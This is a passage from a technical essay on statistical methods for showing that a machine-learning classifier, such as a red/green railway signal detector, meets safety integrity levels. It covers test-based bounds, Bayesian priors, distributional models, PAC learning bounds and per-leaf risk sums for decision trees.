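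Developers cannot make up for a small test set by drawing new random samples from it because, as Braband and Schäbe point out, this mostly reproduces the original sample. Simulated cases or recombined sensor data can add information, but only if the model used to generate them is correct. Theorists can also calculate bounds on the error rate from the training data. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) propose combining such bounds with error rates measured in controlled experiments, but note that for deep neural networks the bounds were still orders of magnitude above the measured errors.

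### Counting what was known before the test

The 3/n rule uses only the test results, even if engineers have examined the classifier for years. Bayesian inference can also use what they learned earlier. The assessor describes this knowledge as a probability distribution over the possible values of p, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. However, nobody can honestly specify a complete prior, so the assessor has to make up some of its details. When the test produces few or no errors, those details can determine the result.

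Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only a few facts. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed for self-driving cars, there are three:

- an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the required bound;
- the assessor's confidence θ, before the test, that p is no higher than ε;
- a floor below which p cannot lie, for example because tyres sometimes burst.

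Infinitely many priors fit these facts. The method finds the one that leads to the lowest confidence in the required bound after the test. If the test was free of errors, this worst prior puts all of the probability θ exactly at ε, the least favourable value that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the required bound, since a classifier that only narrowly misses the requirement is the hardest kind of bad classifier to expose. The confidence that p meets the required bound is then

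θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where p now stands for the required bound.

Suppose a red and green classifier must have a failure probability below 0.001. Its developers aimed for 0.0001, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that they succeeded. After 830 error-free tests, the first term is 0.9 × 0.920 = 0.828 and the second is 0.1 × 0.436 = 0.044. The assessor's confidence rises to 0.828/0.872, or 95 percent. The zero-error rule would have required 3,000 tests.

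The number of tests required depends on the assessor's prior confidence. At 50 percent, the classifier needs 3,270 error-free tests, slightly more than under the 3/n rule, and at 10 percent it needs 5,710. At 95 percent it needs none, because the assessor was already confident enough before the test. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for fatal accidents. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. With 90 percent prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer, 69 million miles are enough, but with 10 percent, 476 million are needed. No amount of driving can support a bound lower than the engineering goal, because the assessor expressed no belief about smaller values.

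A single error can eliminate the gain. The worst prior then moves the trusted 90 percent down to the floor, where an error is so unlikely that observing one is strong evidence against the assessor's belief. If the floor in the example is one in a million, the classifier needs about 7,660 tests if one of them produces an error, compared with 4,740 under the Clopper-Pearson bound.

Salako and Muhammad show that very weak prior knowledge can greatly increase the number of tests needed. With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p alike, 4,602 error-free tests give a 99 percent probability that the system will handle the next 46 inputs correctly. If the assessor accepts only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of p, the same claim requires between 39,000 and 47,000 error-free tests in the worst case. With some choices of ranges, a single failure makes the claim unprovable,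 no matter how many successes follow.

The method therefore depends on the reasons for the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be sound. They rely chiefly on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, but a trained classifier on its own has no such backup. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose starting from formal verification. If a program has proved that the classifier's answer stays constant in regions around known examples, ε can be the share of operation outside those regions, and 1 − θ the doubt about the proof and its assumptions. They concede that rigorously quantifying that doubt is an open problem.

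Even strong prior confidence does not make the most demanding targets practical to test. Prior confidence of 90 percent reduces the testing needed by at most a factor of four, whereas SIL 4 is a thousand times stricter than SIL 1. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. The 2020 framework for neural networks reports a belief that dependence matters little when failures are rare, but later work that Salako and Muhammad cite found that small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

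### Why more images may not help

Goldman and Tsotsos reject the assumption on which all these calculations rest. Their paper's subtitle is *Why You Will Never Have Enough Images*. They classify the usual class-by-class collection of pictures as a quota sample, from which statisticians can draw reliable conclusions only under four assumptions. For pictures of railway signals, these would be roughly as follows:

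- the groups, such as "red signal in rain", account for the differences in how likely a picture is to enter the collection;
- within each group, the selection is close to random;
- a reliable outside source gives each group's share of real operation;
- situations that never get into the collection are no harder for the classifier than those that do.

The last assumption is nearly impossible to check because it concerns images that nobody has. Collecting more images in the same way does not solve this problem. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that image classifiers performed much worse on new test sets, even when researchers had assembled those sets by the same process as the originals.

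The argument is sound for such collections, but the subtitle is misleading because the problem is how people choose the images. The paper estimates that a camera could take at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different pictures of about 1.4 million pixels each. That number doesn't matter for a random sample, because the 3/n rule does not depend on population size. 3,000 random draws support a bound of 0.001 whether there are a million possible pictures or 10⁴⁰⁰. The paper's exception for a hospital's X-rays would also cover a camera that records every signal its train passes for a year, provided the claim is limited to that line and conditions there stay much the same.

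### Which targets testing can reach

Hours of operation can replace test cases. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, apply the 3/n rule to the upper limit of each SIL on the hourly scale. At 95 percent confidence, SIL 1 requires 3 × 10⁵ failure-free hours, and each further level requires ten times more, up to 3 × 10⁸ hours for SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe cite the same figure for SIL 4 but 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1, which matches the strict end of the SIL 1 band. They write that practical experience shows such totals are hard to accumulate. A single machine running without a break would need 34 years to reach 3 × 10⁵ hours, about 340 years to reach 3 × 10⁶ and about 34,000 years to reach 3 × 10⁸.

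Testing on a whole fleet takes less time. Suppose that 1,000 trains each run 12 hours a day and meet two red signals an hour, and that the classifier runs on board without controlling anything. The signalling system records which signals were red, so it can supply the labels. The fleet would pass the 600,000 red signals needed for SIL 1 in 25 days. SIL 2 would take eight months, SIL 3 nearly seven years and SIL 4 about 68 years. All these times assume that the classifier makes no dangerous errors.

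On the per-demand scale, SIL 4 requires a seemingly manageable 30,000 error-free demands, but few classifiers are called on rarely enough for that scale to apply.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that test hours count only for the version of the software that was tested. Retraining the classifier therefore puts earlier evidence in doubt. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing a new version needs after its predecessor has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80 percent confidence, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

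Ladkin and Littlewood also warn developers against simply "plugging in the numbers" from their logs. The logs are valid evidence only if someone detected every failure and future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. Hidden influences can also make the logs misleading. In one case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a jammer. A frozen classifier that judges each input separately avoids one common problem, because its answers cannot depend on what happened earlier in the run. Ladkin considers this kind of evidence almost useless for operating systems because their behavior can depend on earlier events.

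Most of the experts discussing the 2010 standard thought it implausible that companies would have good enough data even for SIL 2, according to *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to a system-safety mailing list. They were thinking of existing service records, and a large fleet that collects and labels its data automatically could do better. Braband and Schäbe (2022) also expect tests and operating experience to suffice only for low levels such as SIL 1. They believe developers will usually need an analytical proof for higher levels, which requires at least a partial model of the process that generates the data.

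## Modelling how the data arise

Each further safety integrity level needs ten times as many error-free tests, so direct testing soon becomes impractical. The alternative is to make an assumption about how the data arise, check it as far as possible, and derive the failure probability from it. An assumption about the whole distribution of the readings gives a small failure probability. If we instead assume something about the shape of the border between red and green, and the assumption is true, it can rule out dangerous failures altogether.

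### The case for a model

Braband and Schäbe draw on other branches of safety engineering, where, they write, analytical safety proofs for computer architectures and data transmission succeed only when someone finds a sensible model. In data transmission, engineers often use the binary symmetric channel, which flips each transmitted bit with the same small probability, independently of all the others. If this probability is 0.001, a message has 100 bits, and the receiver detects any message with up to three flipped bits, then a corrupted message can get through only if four or more bits flip. This happens in fewer than four messages in a million. An engineer can estimate the flip probability from about a thousand messages, whereas directly testing how often corrupted messages get through would take roughly a million. However, the calculation depends on bits flipping independently. If lightning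 flips them in bursts, the calculated figure is far too low.

Anscombe's four data sets, which share one fitted line, show how a model can go wrong. Braband and Schäbe use them to derive requirements for machine learning:

- Where the points follow a curve, a straight line will never fit, however much data the engineer collects, so the model must have the right form.
- Where all the points but one have the same x-value, the remaining point alone fixes the slope, so the data must cover the conditions of use.
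- Where one outlier tilts the line, the engineer needs a way to detect it.
- Even where the line fits well, the measure of fit depends on the chosen loss function.

Because errors tend to recur on similar inputs, they conclude that a classifier should either label all its training data correctly or have an error probability that its developer can calculate well.

Such calculations have a precedent in IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety-related sensor systems, which derives the probability of a dangerous output from the probability distribution of the sensor's output. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes using the same criteria for trained software, because its output, like a sensor's, varies with the environment.

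Schäbe, writing later with Shubinsky and Rozenberg, was more sceptical. In *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems* (2024), they call analytical methods the main tool for preparing safety cases, but doubt that these methods suit automatic train operation, because such systems spread their functions over many connected parts and engineers may be unable to express the whole safety question in formulas. That doubt is less serious for a frozen classifier with one or two inputs.

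### Two normal populations and one threshold

Braband and Schäbe work through a case with a single input, which they call academic because they assume that the true model is known. Each object belongs to a "left" or a "right" population, and the readings in each population are normally distributed. In the signal example, red signals would be the left population and green signals the right. The classifier labels a signal red if its reading is at most z and green otherwise.

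Write m₁ and σ₁ for the mean and spread (standard deviation) of the red readings, and m₂ and σ₂ for those of the green ones. The two error probabilities are

α = 1 − Φ((z − m₁)/σ₁)

β = Φ((z − m₂)/σ₂)

where Φ(u) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point u standard deviations above its mean. α is the probability that the classifier labels a red signal green, which is the dangerous failure, and β is the probability that it labels a green signal red. With means of 0 and 6, spreads of 1 and a threshold of 3, both are 1 − Φ(3) = 0.00135, or about one in 740.

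In practice the developer has to estimate the means and spreads from samples, and the estimates may be too favourable. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace them with confidence bounds, each of which is wrong with probability γ. The dangerous error depends on the bounds for the red mean and the red spread. If either bound is wrong, in the worst case the classifier fails every time, so the total probability of failure is at most α + 2γ.

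They compare this total with the algorithm's share of the allowed failure probability. A SIL 1 function may fail on demand with a probability of at most 0.1. They assign half of that to the hardware and half to the algorithm, and suggest dividing the algorithm's 0.05 into α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

Suppose that 100 red training readings happen to have a mean of exactly 0 and a spread of exactly 1. For γ = 0.0125, the calculation is as follows:

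- The upper bound on the mean is 0 + 2.276 × 1/√100 = 0.228, where 2.276 comes from Student's t distribution with 99 degrees of freedom.
- The upper bound on the spread is 1 × √(99/70.2) = 1.188, where 70.2 is the value that a chi-squared variable with 99 degrees of freedom falls below with probability 0.0125.
- The bound on the dangerous error is α = 1 − Φ((3 − 0.228)/1.188) = 0.0098.

The total is 0.0098 + 0.025, or about 0.035, so the classifier meets its SIL 1 share. Most of the total comes from uncertainty in the estimates.

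Adding γ to α treats this doubt as a probability of failure, which an ordinary confidence level does not provide. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge this and say that their reading of γ is Bayesian and needs an appropriate prior. Unlike a test result, the bounds describe the red population rather than a particular classifier, so the developer can choose z after seeing the data without invalidating the bounds.

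### Bounds that point the wrong way

With a positive t value, the printed formulas bound the means in the wrong direction. Braband and Schäbe correctly say that the bounds should make the misclassification error large, which requires an upper bound on the left mean and a lower bound on the right mean, so that the two populations move towards each other. But alongside the formulas they call for a lower bound on the left mean and an upper bound on the right one. The formulas give these bounds, which move the populations apart. In the example, the red mean becomes −0.228 and α drops to 0.0033, a third of the correct bound.

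The formula for the spread is similarly easy to misread. It divides by a chi-squared quantile with "1 − γ coverage", which a reader could take to be the upper quantile, 133.2. The upper bound on the spread would then be 0.86, which is lower than the estimate itself. Together the two mistakes give α = 0.00009, about a hundred times too low. Comparing the result with the plain estimate of α, here 0.00135, catches both mistakes, because a confidence bound must never make the classifier look safer than the plain estimate does.

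### What happens at a target of 10⁻⁴

For SIL 4 the limit is 10⁻⁴ per demand. If the hardware again takes half, α + 2γ must not exceed 5 × 10⁻⁵. With the earlier γ of 0.0125, 2γ alone is 500 times this allowance, so even a classifier that never failed would exceed it. Splitting the allowance in the same proportions gives α = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵.

Such a small γ makes the bounds much looser. With 100 red readings, the bound on the mean rises to 0.44 and the bound on the spread to 1.40, so the developer has to move the threshold towards the green readings. The table shows how far the threshold has to move if the sample mean and spread are still exactly 0 and 1.

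| Red training readings | Threshold needed | Green signals labelled red |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.1 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.2 | 3.8% |
| Mean and spread known exactly | 3.9 | 1.7% |

With 100 readings, the classifier would stop more than half the trains that had a green signal. That proportion becomes tolerable with 10,000 readings, which is still far fewer than the 424,000 error-free red cases that testing alone would need to show α below 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ with the same confidence.

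That saving depends entirely on the far tail of the red distribution, where there are hardly any data. Suppose the red readings follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, rescaled to a spread of 1. At a threshold of 3, the dangerous error is then 0.0059, about four times the 0.00135 for a normal distribution. At 4.2 it is 0.0014, which is over a hundred times the figure for a normal distribution and 28 times the algorithm's whole allowance.

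Developers can test for normality by comparing the sample with a normal distribution. A sample of 10,000 would reveal this heavier tail, since about 18 readings would lie above 4, compared with 0.3 on average under a normal distribution. A sample of 100 probably would not reveal it. Rarer departures are harder to find. If one red signal in 10,000 reaches the camera through a dirty lens and looks green, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁴, twice the allowance, and a sample of 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing no such case. Showing that such cases make up at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ of red signals takes 60,000 red cases by the 3/n rule, as many as a direct test of the same bound on the failure probability at 95 percent confidence.

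The model therefore reduces the amount of data needed only if the engineer has some other reason to trust the tail. Braband and Schäbe expect safety proofs to be easier for data whose structure comes from the physics of the source, as with some sensors. But the usual physical argument for a normal distribution, that a measurement error is the sum of many small independent disturbances, is least accurate in the tails.

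### Assuming only a threshold

A developer can also make an assumption about the border between the classes without assuming how the readings are distributed. The simplest such assumption, which makes the classes separable, is that every reading below some unknown value c is red and every reading above it is green.

Lecture notes by Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *COS 511*, analyse a learner that puts its threshold midway between the highest red example and the lowest green one. It errs only on readings between its own threshold and c. To bound that error, mark off a stretch just above c that contains a share ε of all readings. If at least one training example falls in the stretch, the learner's threshold cannot lie beyond it. All n examples miss the stretch with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The same holds for a stretch just below c, so the total error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ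 if

n ≥ (1/ε) ln(2/δ)

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3,700 examples.

The midpoint is a poor choice for a railway because it puts part of the uncertain gap on the green side. If the developer instead puts the threshold at the lowest green example, so that the whole gap counts as red, dangerous failures become impossible, because every reading above a known green one must also be green. However, green readings between c and the threshold are then classified as red, which is an availability error. This error occurs only when a new signal is green and reads lower than all the green examples so far. If n + 1 readings arrive in random order, the last one is the lowest green with probability at most 1/(n + 1), so after 1,000 examples, at most about one signal in 1,000 causes a needless stop on average.

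The safety claim here does not depend on the amount of data or on the operational profile. If the classifier is used on a line with different lighting and c stays the same, it may stop more trains needlessly, but it still never labels a red signal green. Neither direct testing nor the two-population model gives this guarantee.

Everything then depends on whether c exists. A single red example above a green one shows that c does not exist or that a label is wrong, but a clean gap in the data does not prove that c exists. The two normal populations described earlier overlap, since a bell curve never reaches zero. Even so, about nine in ten samples with 100 readings from each class would show a clean gap. A developer who trusted the gap would typically put the threshold near 3.5 and declare dangerous failures impossible, although their true probability would be about 0.0002 per red signal. New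 data can only put an upper bound on how common such exceptions are. After 3,000 new readings with no red one above the threshold, the bound is 0.001, the same as for a black-box test.

### Assuming a rectangle

The same reasoning works in the two-input problem if the green points fill a rectangle whose sides are parallel to the axes, like the green leaf of the three-leaf tree. Klivans and Sherstov (2005), in *CS 395T Computational Learning Theory*, describe a learner that draws the tightest rectangle around the positive examples. If green is the positive class, this rectangle always lies inside the true one, because every green example does. Every point the learner labels green is therefore green, so dangerous failures are again impossible.

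Its only errors are green points in the margin between the two rectangles. Lay four bands along the inner edges of the true rectangle, each holding a share ε/4 of all points. If every band contains an example, the learned rectangle reaches into all four and the margin holds at most ε. The chance that all n examples miss a particular band is (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, and the chance that they miss at least one of the four is at most four times that. Setting this equal to δ gives the sufficient sample size

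n ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ)

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is 4,000 × ln 80, or about 17,500 examples. If the developer already knows that the green rectangle reaches the right and bottom edges of the square, as in the running example, only two edges are uncertain and about 7,400 examples are enough. Without that knowledge, each extra input adds two uncertain edges, so ten inputs need about 120,000 examples.

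If the red points form the rectangle instead, the learner draws the tightest box around the red examples, and every error is a red point outside the box that the learner labels green. The bound of 0.001 still holds, but it now limits dangerous failures rather than needless stops. To rule out dangerous failures, the developer can make the program answer "green" only when stretching the red box to include the new point would also enclose a known green example. This causes more needless stops, because the program treats large areas without green examples as red.

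The developer can test the rectangle assumption by looking for red points inside the green box. If the true border ran diagonally across the square, the tightest box around the green points would cover almost the whole square and contain nearly all the red points, so the mistake would be obvious. A small red notch in one corner of the box is much harder to see. If one point in 10,000 falls in the notch, there is a 17 percent probability that a sample of 17,500 points includes none from it.

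In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues identify which kinds of region allow bounds of this sort for any distribution of points. The essential condition is a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that regions of that kind can divide into two classes in every possible way. The dimension is 1 for a threshold with red always below it, and 4 for a rectangle. It is infinite for decision trees with unlimited leaves, so assuming that some tree is correct gives no such bound until the developer limits the size of the tree.

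### Programs that check their own assumptions

Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*, note that no finite number of samples is enough to test whether an unknown distribution is the standard normal one. If someone drew a trillion values from a normal distribution, stored them, and then served random picks from this list, the list would not be a normal distribution, but nobody could tell the difference until values began to repeat.

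Such a list would be harmless for the red and green classifier, because the list's tail is almost the same as that of the normal distribution. A developer needs to check only the properties that the conclusion depends on. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) describes how a framework called testable learning uses this to get round the impossibility. An ordinary learner that relies on a distributional assumption gives no guarantee if the assumption is false; *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) calls its behaviour in that case "completely undefined". A testable learner either produces a classifier or rejects the data. If it produces a classifier, then with high probability the error is close to the lowest that any classifier of the chosen kind could achieve, whether or not the assumption holds. If the assumption holds, the learner will probably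 not reject the data.

Chen and colleagues apply the idea to testing whether a flat boundary, such as a straight line in the plane, separates two classes. Their program can accept, reject, or report that the distribution is not the one it expected. For d inputs, known methods need about √d labelled samples if the data are standard normal, but roughly d if the distribution is unknown. The new program can ask for the label of any point, and needs on the order of d^(2/3) such queries. If the variance may differ between directions by even a small fixed percentage, √d samples are no longer enough, and any method that relies on random samples needs at least on the order of d^(2/3) of them.

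These savings are irrelevant with two inputs but matter with many. The option to refuse is useful with any number of inputs, because a refusal on the railway can mean "red". A program that uses the green rectangle could keep comparing its answers with the signalling system's records, and answer "red" everywhere once a red point turned up inside the rectangle. It would still get that point wrong, but it would stop relying on an assumption that the data had contradicted.

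## Decision trees: adding up the risk leaf by leaf

An engineer can assess each leaf of a decision tree separately and add up the results. This approach falls between a black-box test, which treats the classifier as a single unit, and a model of the data, which has to describe every reading.

### The leaf-sum formula

Every input ends up in exactly one leaf. A dangerous failure occurs when an input lands in a leaf labelled green but is really red. If the tree has m green leaves, then

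failure probability = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₘqₘ

Here wᵢ is the probability that the next input lands in leaf i, and qᵢ is the probability that an input in that leaf is really red. The sum omits red leaves because they can cause only availability errors. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) proves the corresponding formula for all errors by adding up the wrongly labelled part of every leaf, including the red ones.

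To turn the formula into a bound, the engineer needs:

- the leaf frequencies w under the operational profile;
- for each green leaf, the number of fresh test points that landed there and how many of them were red;
- a confidence level, and a rule for dividing the permitted doubt among the leaves.

The leaf frequencies are the easiest to estimate because they require no labels. A million independent readings from ordinary service are enough to estimate a leaf frequency of 7 percent to within about 0.05 percentage points.

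### A tree with five leaves

With its x₁ threshold moved to 0.45, the three-leaf tree outputs green where x₁ > 0.45 and x₂ ≤ 0.7. Two more splits divide this green rectangle into a strip along its left edge (x₁ ≤ 0.55), a strip along its top edge (x₂ > 0.6) and the interior. All three parts stay green, so the tree's outputs do not change, but the engineer can now examine the borders separately.

Suppose the inputs spread evenly over the square, and red and green readings overlap slightly. The developer tests the tree on 10,000 fresh points and finds two red points among those the tree labels green, both in the left strip. To be 95 percent confident that all three leaf bounds hold, the developer allows each a 1.67 percent chance of being wrong. The Clopper-Pearson method then gives the following results.

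| Green leaf | Share of inputs | Test points | Red points | Bound on q | Share × bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left strip | 7% | 700 | 2 | 0.0110 | 0.00077 |
| Top strip | 4.5% | 450 | 0 | 0.0091 | 0.00041 |
| Interior | 27% | 2,700 | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.00041 |

The total is 0.0016. A single bound for the whole tree, with two errors in 10,000 tests, would be 0.00063.

The top strip and the interior contribute the same amount to the total, although the interior is six times the size of the strip. The interior receives more inputs but also more test points, and the two effects cancel out. When the test follows the operational profile, each error-free leaf therefore adds about the same amount, whatever its size.

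The choice of bound matters. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) addresses a similar problem for an agent that may misperceive its situation, and also combines many Clopper-Pearson bounds with a union bound. It rejects the Wilson interval, which is popular and usually narrower, because that interval can miss the true value too often when errors are rare. For example, after n error-free tests the Wilson bound at 95 percent confidence is about 2.7/n, while the Clopper-Pearson bound is about 3/n. If the true probability is just above 2.7/n, the Wilson bound is false 6.7 percent of the time, which exceeds the 5 percent allowed.

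### Why training leaves look too good

Estimating q from the training data's counts of red and green points in each leaf gives too favourable a result, because CART built the leaves to separate those same points by colour.

If 10 percent of the points in a region are red, scattered at random, a group of 20 training points from that region contains no red ones with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. Among 100 such groups, about 12 will be all green. CART searches for all-green groups and draws boxes around them, but 10 percent of the new points that land in those boxes will be red.

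The simplest remedy is to count errors on separate test data. *Classification Trees with Valid Inference via the Exponential Mechanism* (2025) offers an alternative for developers who cannot set data aside. The algorithm picks each split partly at random, with better splits more likely, which makes it possible to calculate how the search distorted the leaf averages and correct for it. This gives an interval for q in the formula, the average over the whole population that falls into the leaf. The random choices may make the tree somewhat worse.

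### What a separate bound for every leaf costs

The gap between the two kinds of bound widens as the number of leaves grows. Suppose a tree with 20 leaves passes 10,000 tests without an error, and all its leaves count as green, which is the worst case. A single overall bound gives 3/10,000, or 0.0003.

Separate bounds need the same union-bound correction as 20 trees tested on the same points, also known as the Bonferroni correction, so each bound may be wrong with a probability of 0.25 percent. If each leaf receives 500 test points, its bound is ln(400)/500, or 0.012. Since every leaf has the same bound, their weighted sum is also 0.012, which is 40 times the overall bound. In general, the sum for m green leaves, n error-free tests and a permitted error probability δ is about

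m × ln(m/δ)/n

Most of the increase comes from the factor m. The sum allows every leaf to be as bad as its bound permits at the same time, even though a tree that bad would almost certainly have failed the test somewhere.

Calculating the risk leaf by leaf helps the developer find weak leaves. In the five-leaf example, the tree misclassified 2 of the 700 test points in the left strip, or 0.29 percent, against 0.02 percent for the tree as a whole. An assessor who saw only the total would not know that the errors cluster along one border.

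The second is a total that the developer can recalculate without new tests when the leaf frequencies change, for instance when the tree is used on another line. Suppose that the left strip there receives 21 percent of the inputs and the interior 13 percent. With the same leaf bounds, the total is then 0.21 × 0.0110 + 0.045 × 0.0091 + 0.13 × 0.0015, or 0.0029.

The recalculation is valid only if inputs within each leaf keep their distribution. Suppose all the red points in the left strip lie between x₁ = 0.45 and 0.46, which is a tenth of the strip. If ageing cameras push half the strip's readings into that tenth, the red share of the leaf rises from 0.29 to about 1.4 percent, above its bound of 1.1 percent. The leaf frequencies could stay the same, so monitoring them would not reveal the problem.

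### A cheaper way to allow for new frequencies

When a test produces no errors, the developer can recalculate the total without the Bonferroni correction. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) derived a method for this in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. They developed it for nuclear protection systems, which must respond to several kinds of incident. At the Sizewell B power station in Britain, for example, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a failure probability of 10⁻³. Such a test is valid only for the mix of incidents it used, and the real mix may differ.

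Their method also works when the classes are groups of equivalent program inputs, such as the leaves of a decision tree. In *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani automatically extract such classes from trees and forests.

The argument starts from the chance that the whole test is free of errors, which is the product of (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ over all leaves, where nᵢ is the number of tests in leaf i. At 95 percent confidence, the developer rules out every combination of q values for which this product is below 0.05. Because (1 − q)ⁿ is at most exp(−qn), every remaining combination satisfies

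n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + nₘqₘ ≤ ln(1/0.05) = 3.0

The sum n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … works like a budget of 3.0 expected errors, which the worst case can spend on any leaf. It does most damage in the leaf with the highest ratio of operational frequency to number of tests, so the bound on the failure probability is

3.0 × the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ

If the test matches operation, this ratio is 1/n in every leaf, and the bound is the usual 3/n. For the 20-leaf tree, the bound is again 0.0003. If one leaf's share rises from 5 to 20 percent, the bound becomes 3.0 × 0.20/500, or 0.0012. Even if every input landed in the same leaf, the bound would be 0.006, half of the Bonferroni figure. The budget also limits each leaf's q to 3.0/500, or 0.006, for all leaves at once.

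So the Bonferroni correction is unnecessary for an error-free test. It is useful only when the test finds errors, as in the five-leaf tree, because Bishop and Povyakalo's formula does not apply in that case. They assume that engineers correct a nuclear system that fails a test and start again from scratch.

The bound can still rise sharply if a rare class is more common in operation than in the test. In their numerical example, 3,000 error-free tests cover five classes, and the rarest has a share of 0.2 percent and only six tests. The bound is 0.001 if the class shares in operation match those in the test. If the rarest class makes up 10.2 percent of operation, the true bound is 0.040, and their formula gives a slightly pessimistic 0.051. Another 300 tests in that class alone lower the worst-case bound to about 0.0023, whichever class's share rises by ten percentage points. With 300 extra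 tests in every class, the original bound of 0.001 holds for all such shifts.

They also warn against an older formula, which replaces the largest ratio with the sum of wᵢ²/nᵢ. In the same example it gives 0.006 (the paper prints 0.0021), far below the true bound of 0.040. The formula averages over the leaves, but all the danger may be in the one leaf that the test hardly covered.

### Approximating a slanted border

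Because a tree can follow a slanted border only in steps, some of its errors remain however much data the developer collects.

Suppose that the true border is the diagonal of the square and that the tree follows it in m equal steps. Each step has a width of 1/m, and within that width the diagonal also rises by 1/m. The best flat step runs at half the height. It leaves one small triangle on the wrong side above it and one below, each with two sides of 1/(2m) and an area of 1/(8m²). Over m steps, the misclassified area is

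m × 2 × 1/(8m²) = 1/(4m)

If inputs are spread evenly, this is also the probability of an error. Half of the errors are dangerous because they label red inputs green. A staircase of ten steps misclassifies 2.5 percent of inputs, so dangerous errors affect 1.25 percent. To reduce dangerous errors to 0.1 percent of inputs, the tree needs 125 steps.

A better way to use the steps is to label red all m square cells, with sides of 1/m, that the diagonal passes through. No red point then gets a green label. The cells have a total area of 1/m, and half of that area is actually green, so the availability error is 1/(2m). With ten steps, 5 percent of inputs cause needless stops, and with 125 steps only 0.4 percent do. As with the tightest rectangle in the previous section, this prevents dangerous failures however the inputs are distributed, but only if the developer knows where the border runs. If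 the developer knows it only to within some margin, the red cells have to cover that margin too.

A finer staircase has more leaves, and every leaf needs test data. A staircase with m steps has about m green leaves, so if 10,000 tests show no errors, the separate leaf bounds add up to 0.012 for 20 steps and 0.076 for 100. Hang, Liu and Steinwart (2019), in *Best-scored Random Forest Classification*, split a tree's error in a similar way. The error from approximating the true border with boxes shrinks as the tree grows, while the error from having a limited sample increases. They balance the two by adding a penalty of λp² to the training error of a tree with p splits, where the developer chooses λ. A tree without splits has a penalised error of at most 1, so the tree with the lowest penalised error has at most 1/√λ splits, which is 20 for λ = 0.0025.

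The staircase needs many more leaves when there are more inputs. Steps of width 1/m along a slanted plane in three dimensions require on the order of m² leaves. *Learning Verifiable Ensembles for Classification Problems with High Safety Requirements* avoids large models of this kind by combining several small ones. Each small model uses so few inputs that experts can plot it and compare it with what they know about the application.

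### Choosing labels, leaf sizes and refusals

CART labels a leaf by majority vote, so a leaf with 49 percent red points becomes green. That makes sense only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose that labelling a red signal green costs R times as much as a needless stop. Answering green in a leaf then has an expected cost of q × R, and answering red has an expected cost of (1 − q) × 1. Green is the better label only if

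q < 1/(1 + R)

For R = 1,000, the limit is about 0.001. Developers can apply the same weights while the tree grows, by counting each red training point as 1,000 points when they compute the Gini impurity.

This rule also determines how large a leaf must be. If a leaf has 50 test points, all green, its q could still be as high as 0.058 at 95 percent confidence. To justify the label green by showing that q is below 0.001, a leaf needs 3,000 error-free tests if it is the only one, or 6,000 if it is one of 20 with a Bonferroni correction.

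Some training algorithms limit the size of leaves indirectly. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) searches for the tree with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty λ per leaf. It proves that in the best tree, every node that is split contains at least a fraction 2λ of the training points. A split adds one leaf, so it must reduce the training error by at least λ, and a node labelled by majority misclassifies at most half of its points. With λ = 0.005 and 10,000 training points, the best tree never splits a group of fewer than 100. This prevents the tiny boxes around mislabelled points, but 100 points are far too few to support a safety claim about a single leaf.

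Pruning means removing splits from a tree that has grown too large. If both sides of a split have the same label, removing the split doesn't change any of the tree's predictions. In the 20-leaf tree, this removes one term of about 0.0006 from the Bonferroni sum, but it also gives a less detailed picture of where the errors are.

The program can also give no decision in a leaf with too few test points, and the railway then treats the answer as red or asks a driver. The target that Kläs and colleagues set for a stop-sign detector allows this, because it counts a missed sign only if the detector gave no warning. The smallest leaves are the best place to withhold decisions, because they affect few trains, yet every error-free leaf adds about the same amount to the sum of the leaf bounds. Suppose that ten of 20 green leaves together receive 2 percent of the inputs. Withholding decisions in those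 ten lowers that sum from 0.011 to 0.0053 and affects only that 2 percent. The developer should pick these leaves by how often inputs reach them, before looking at the test errors.

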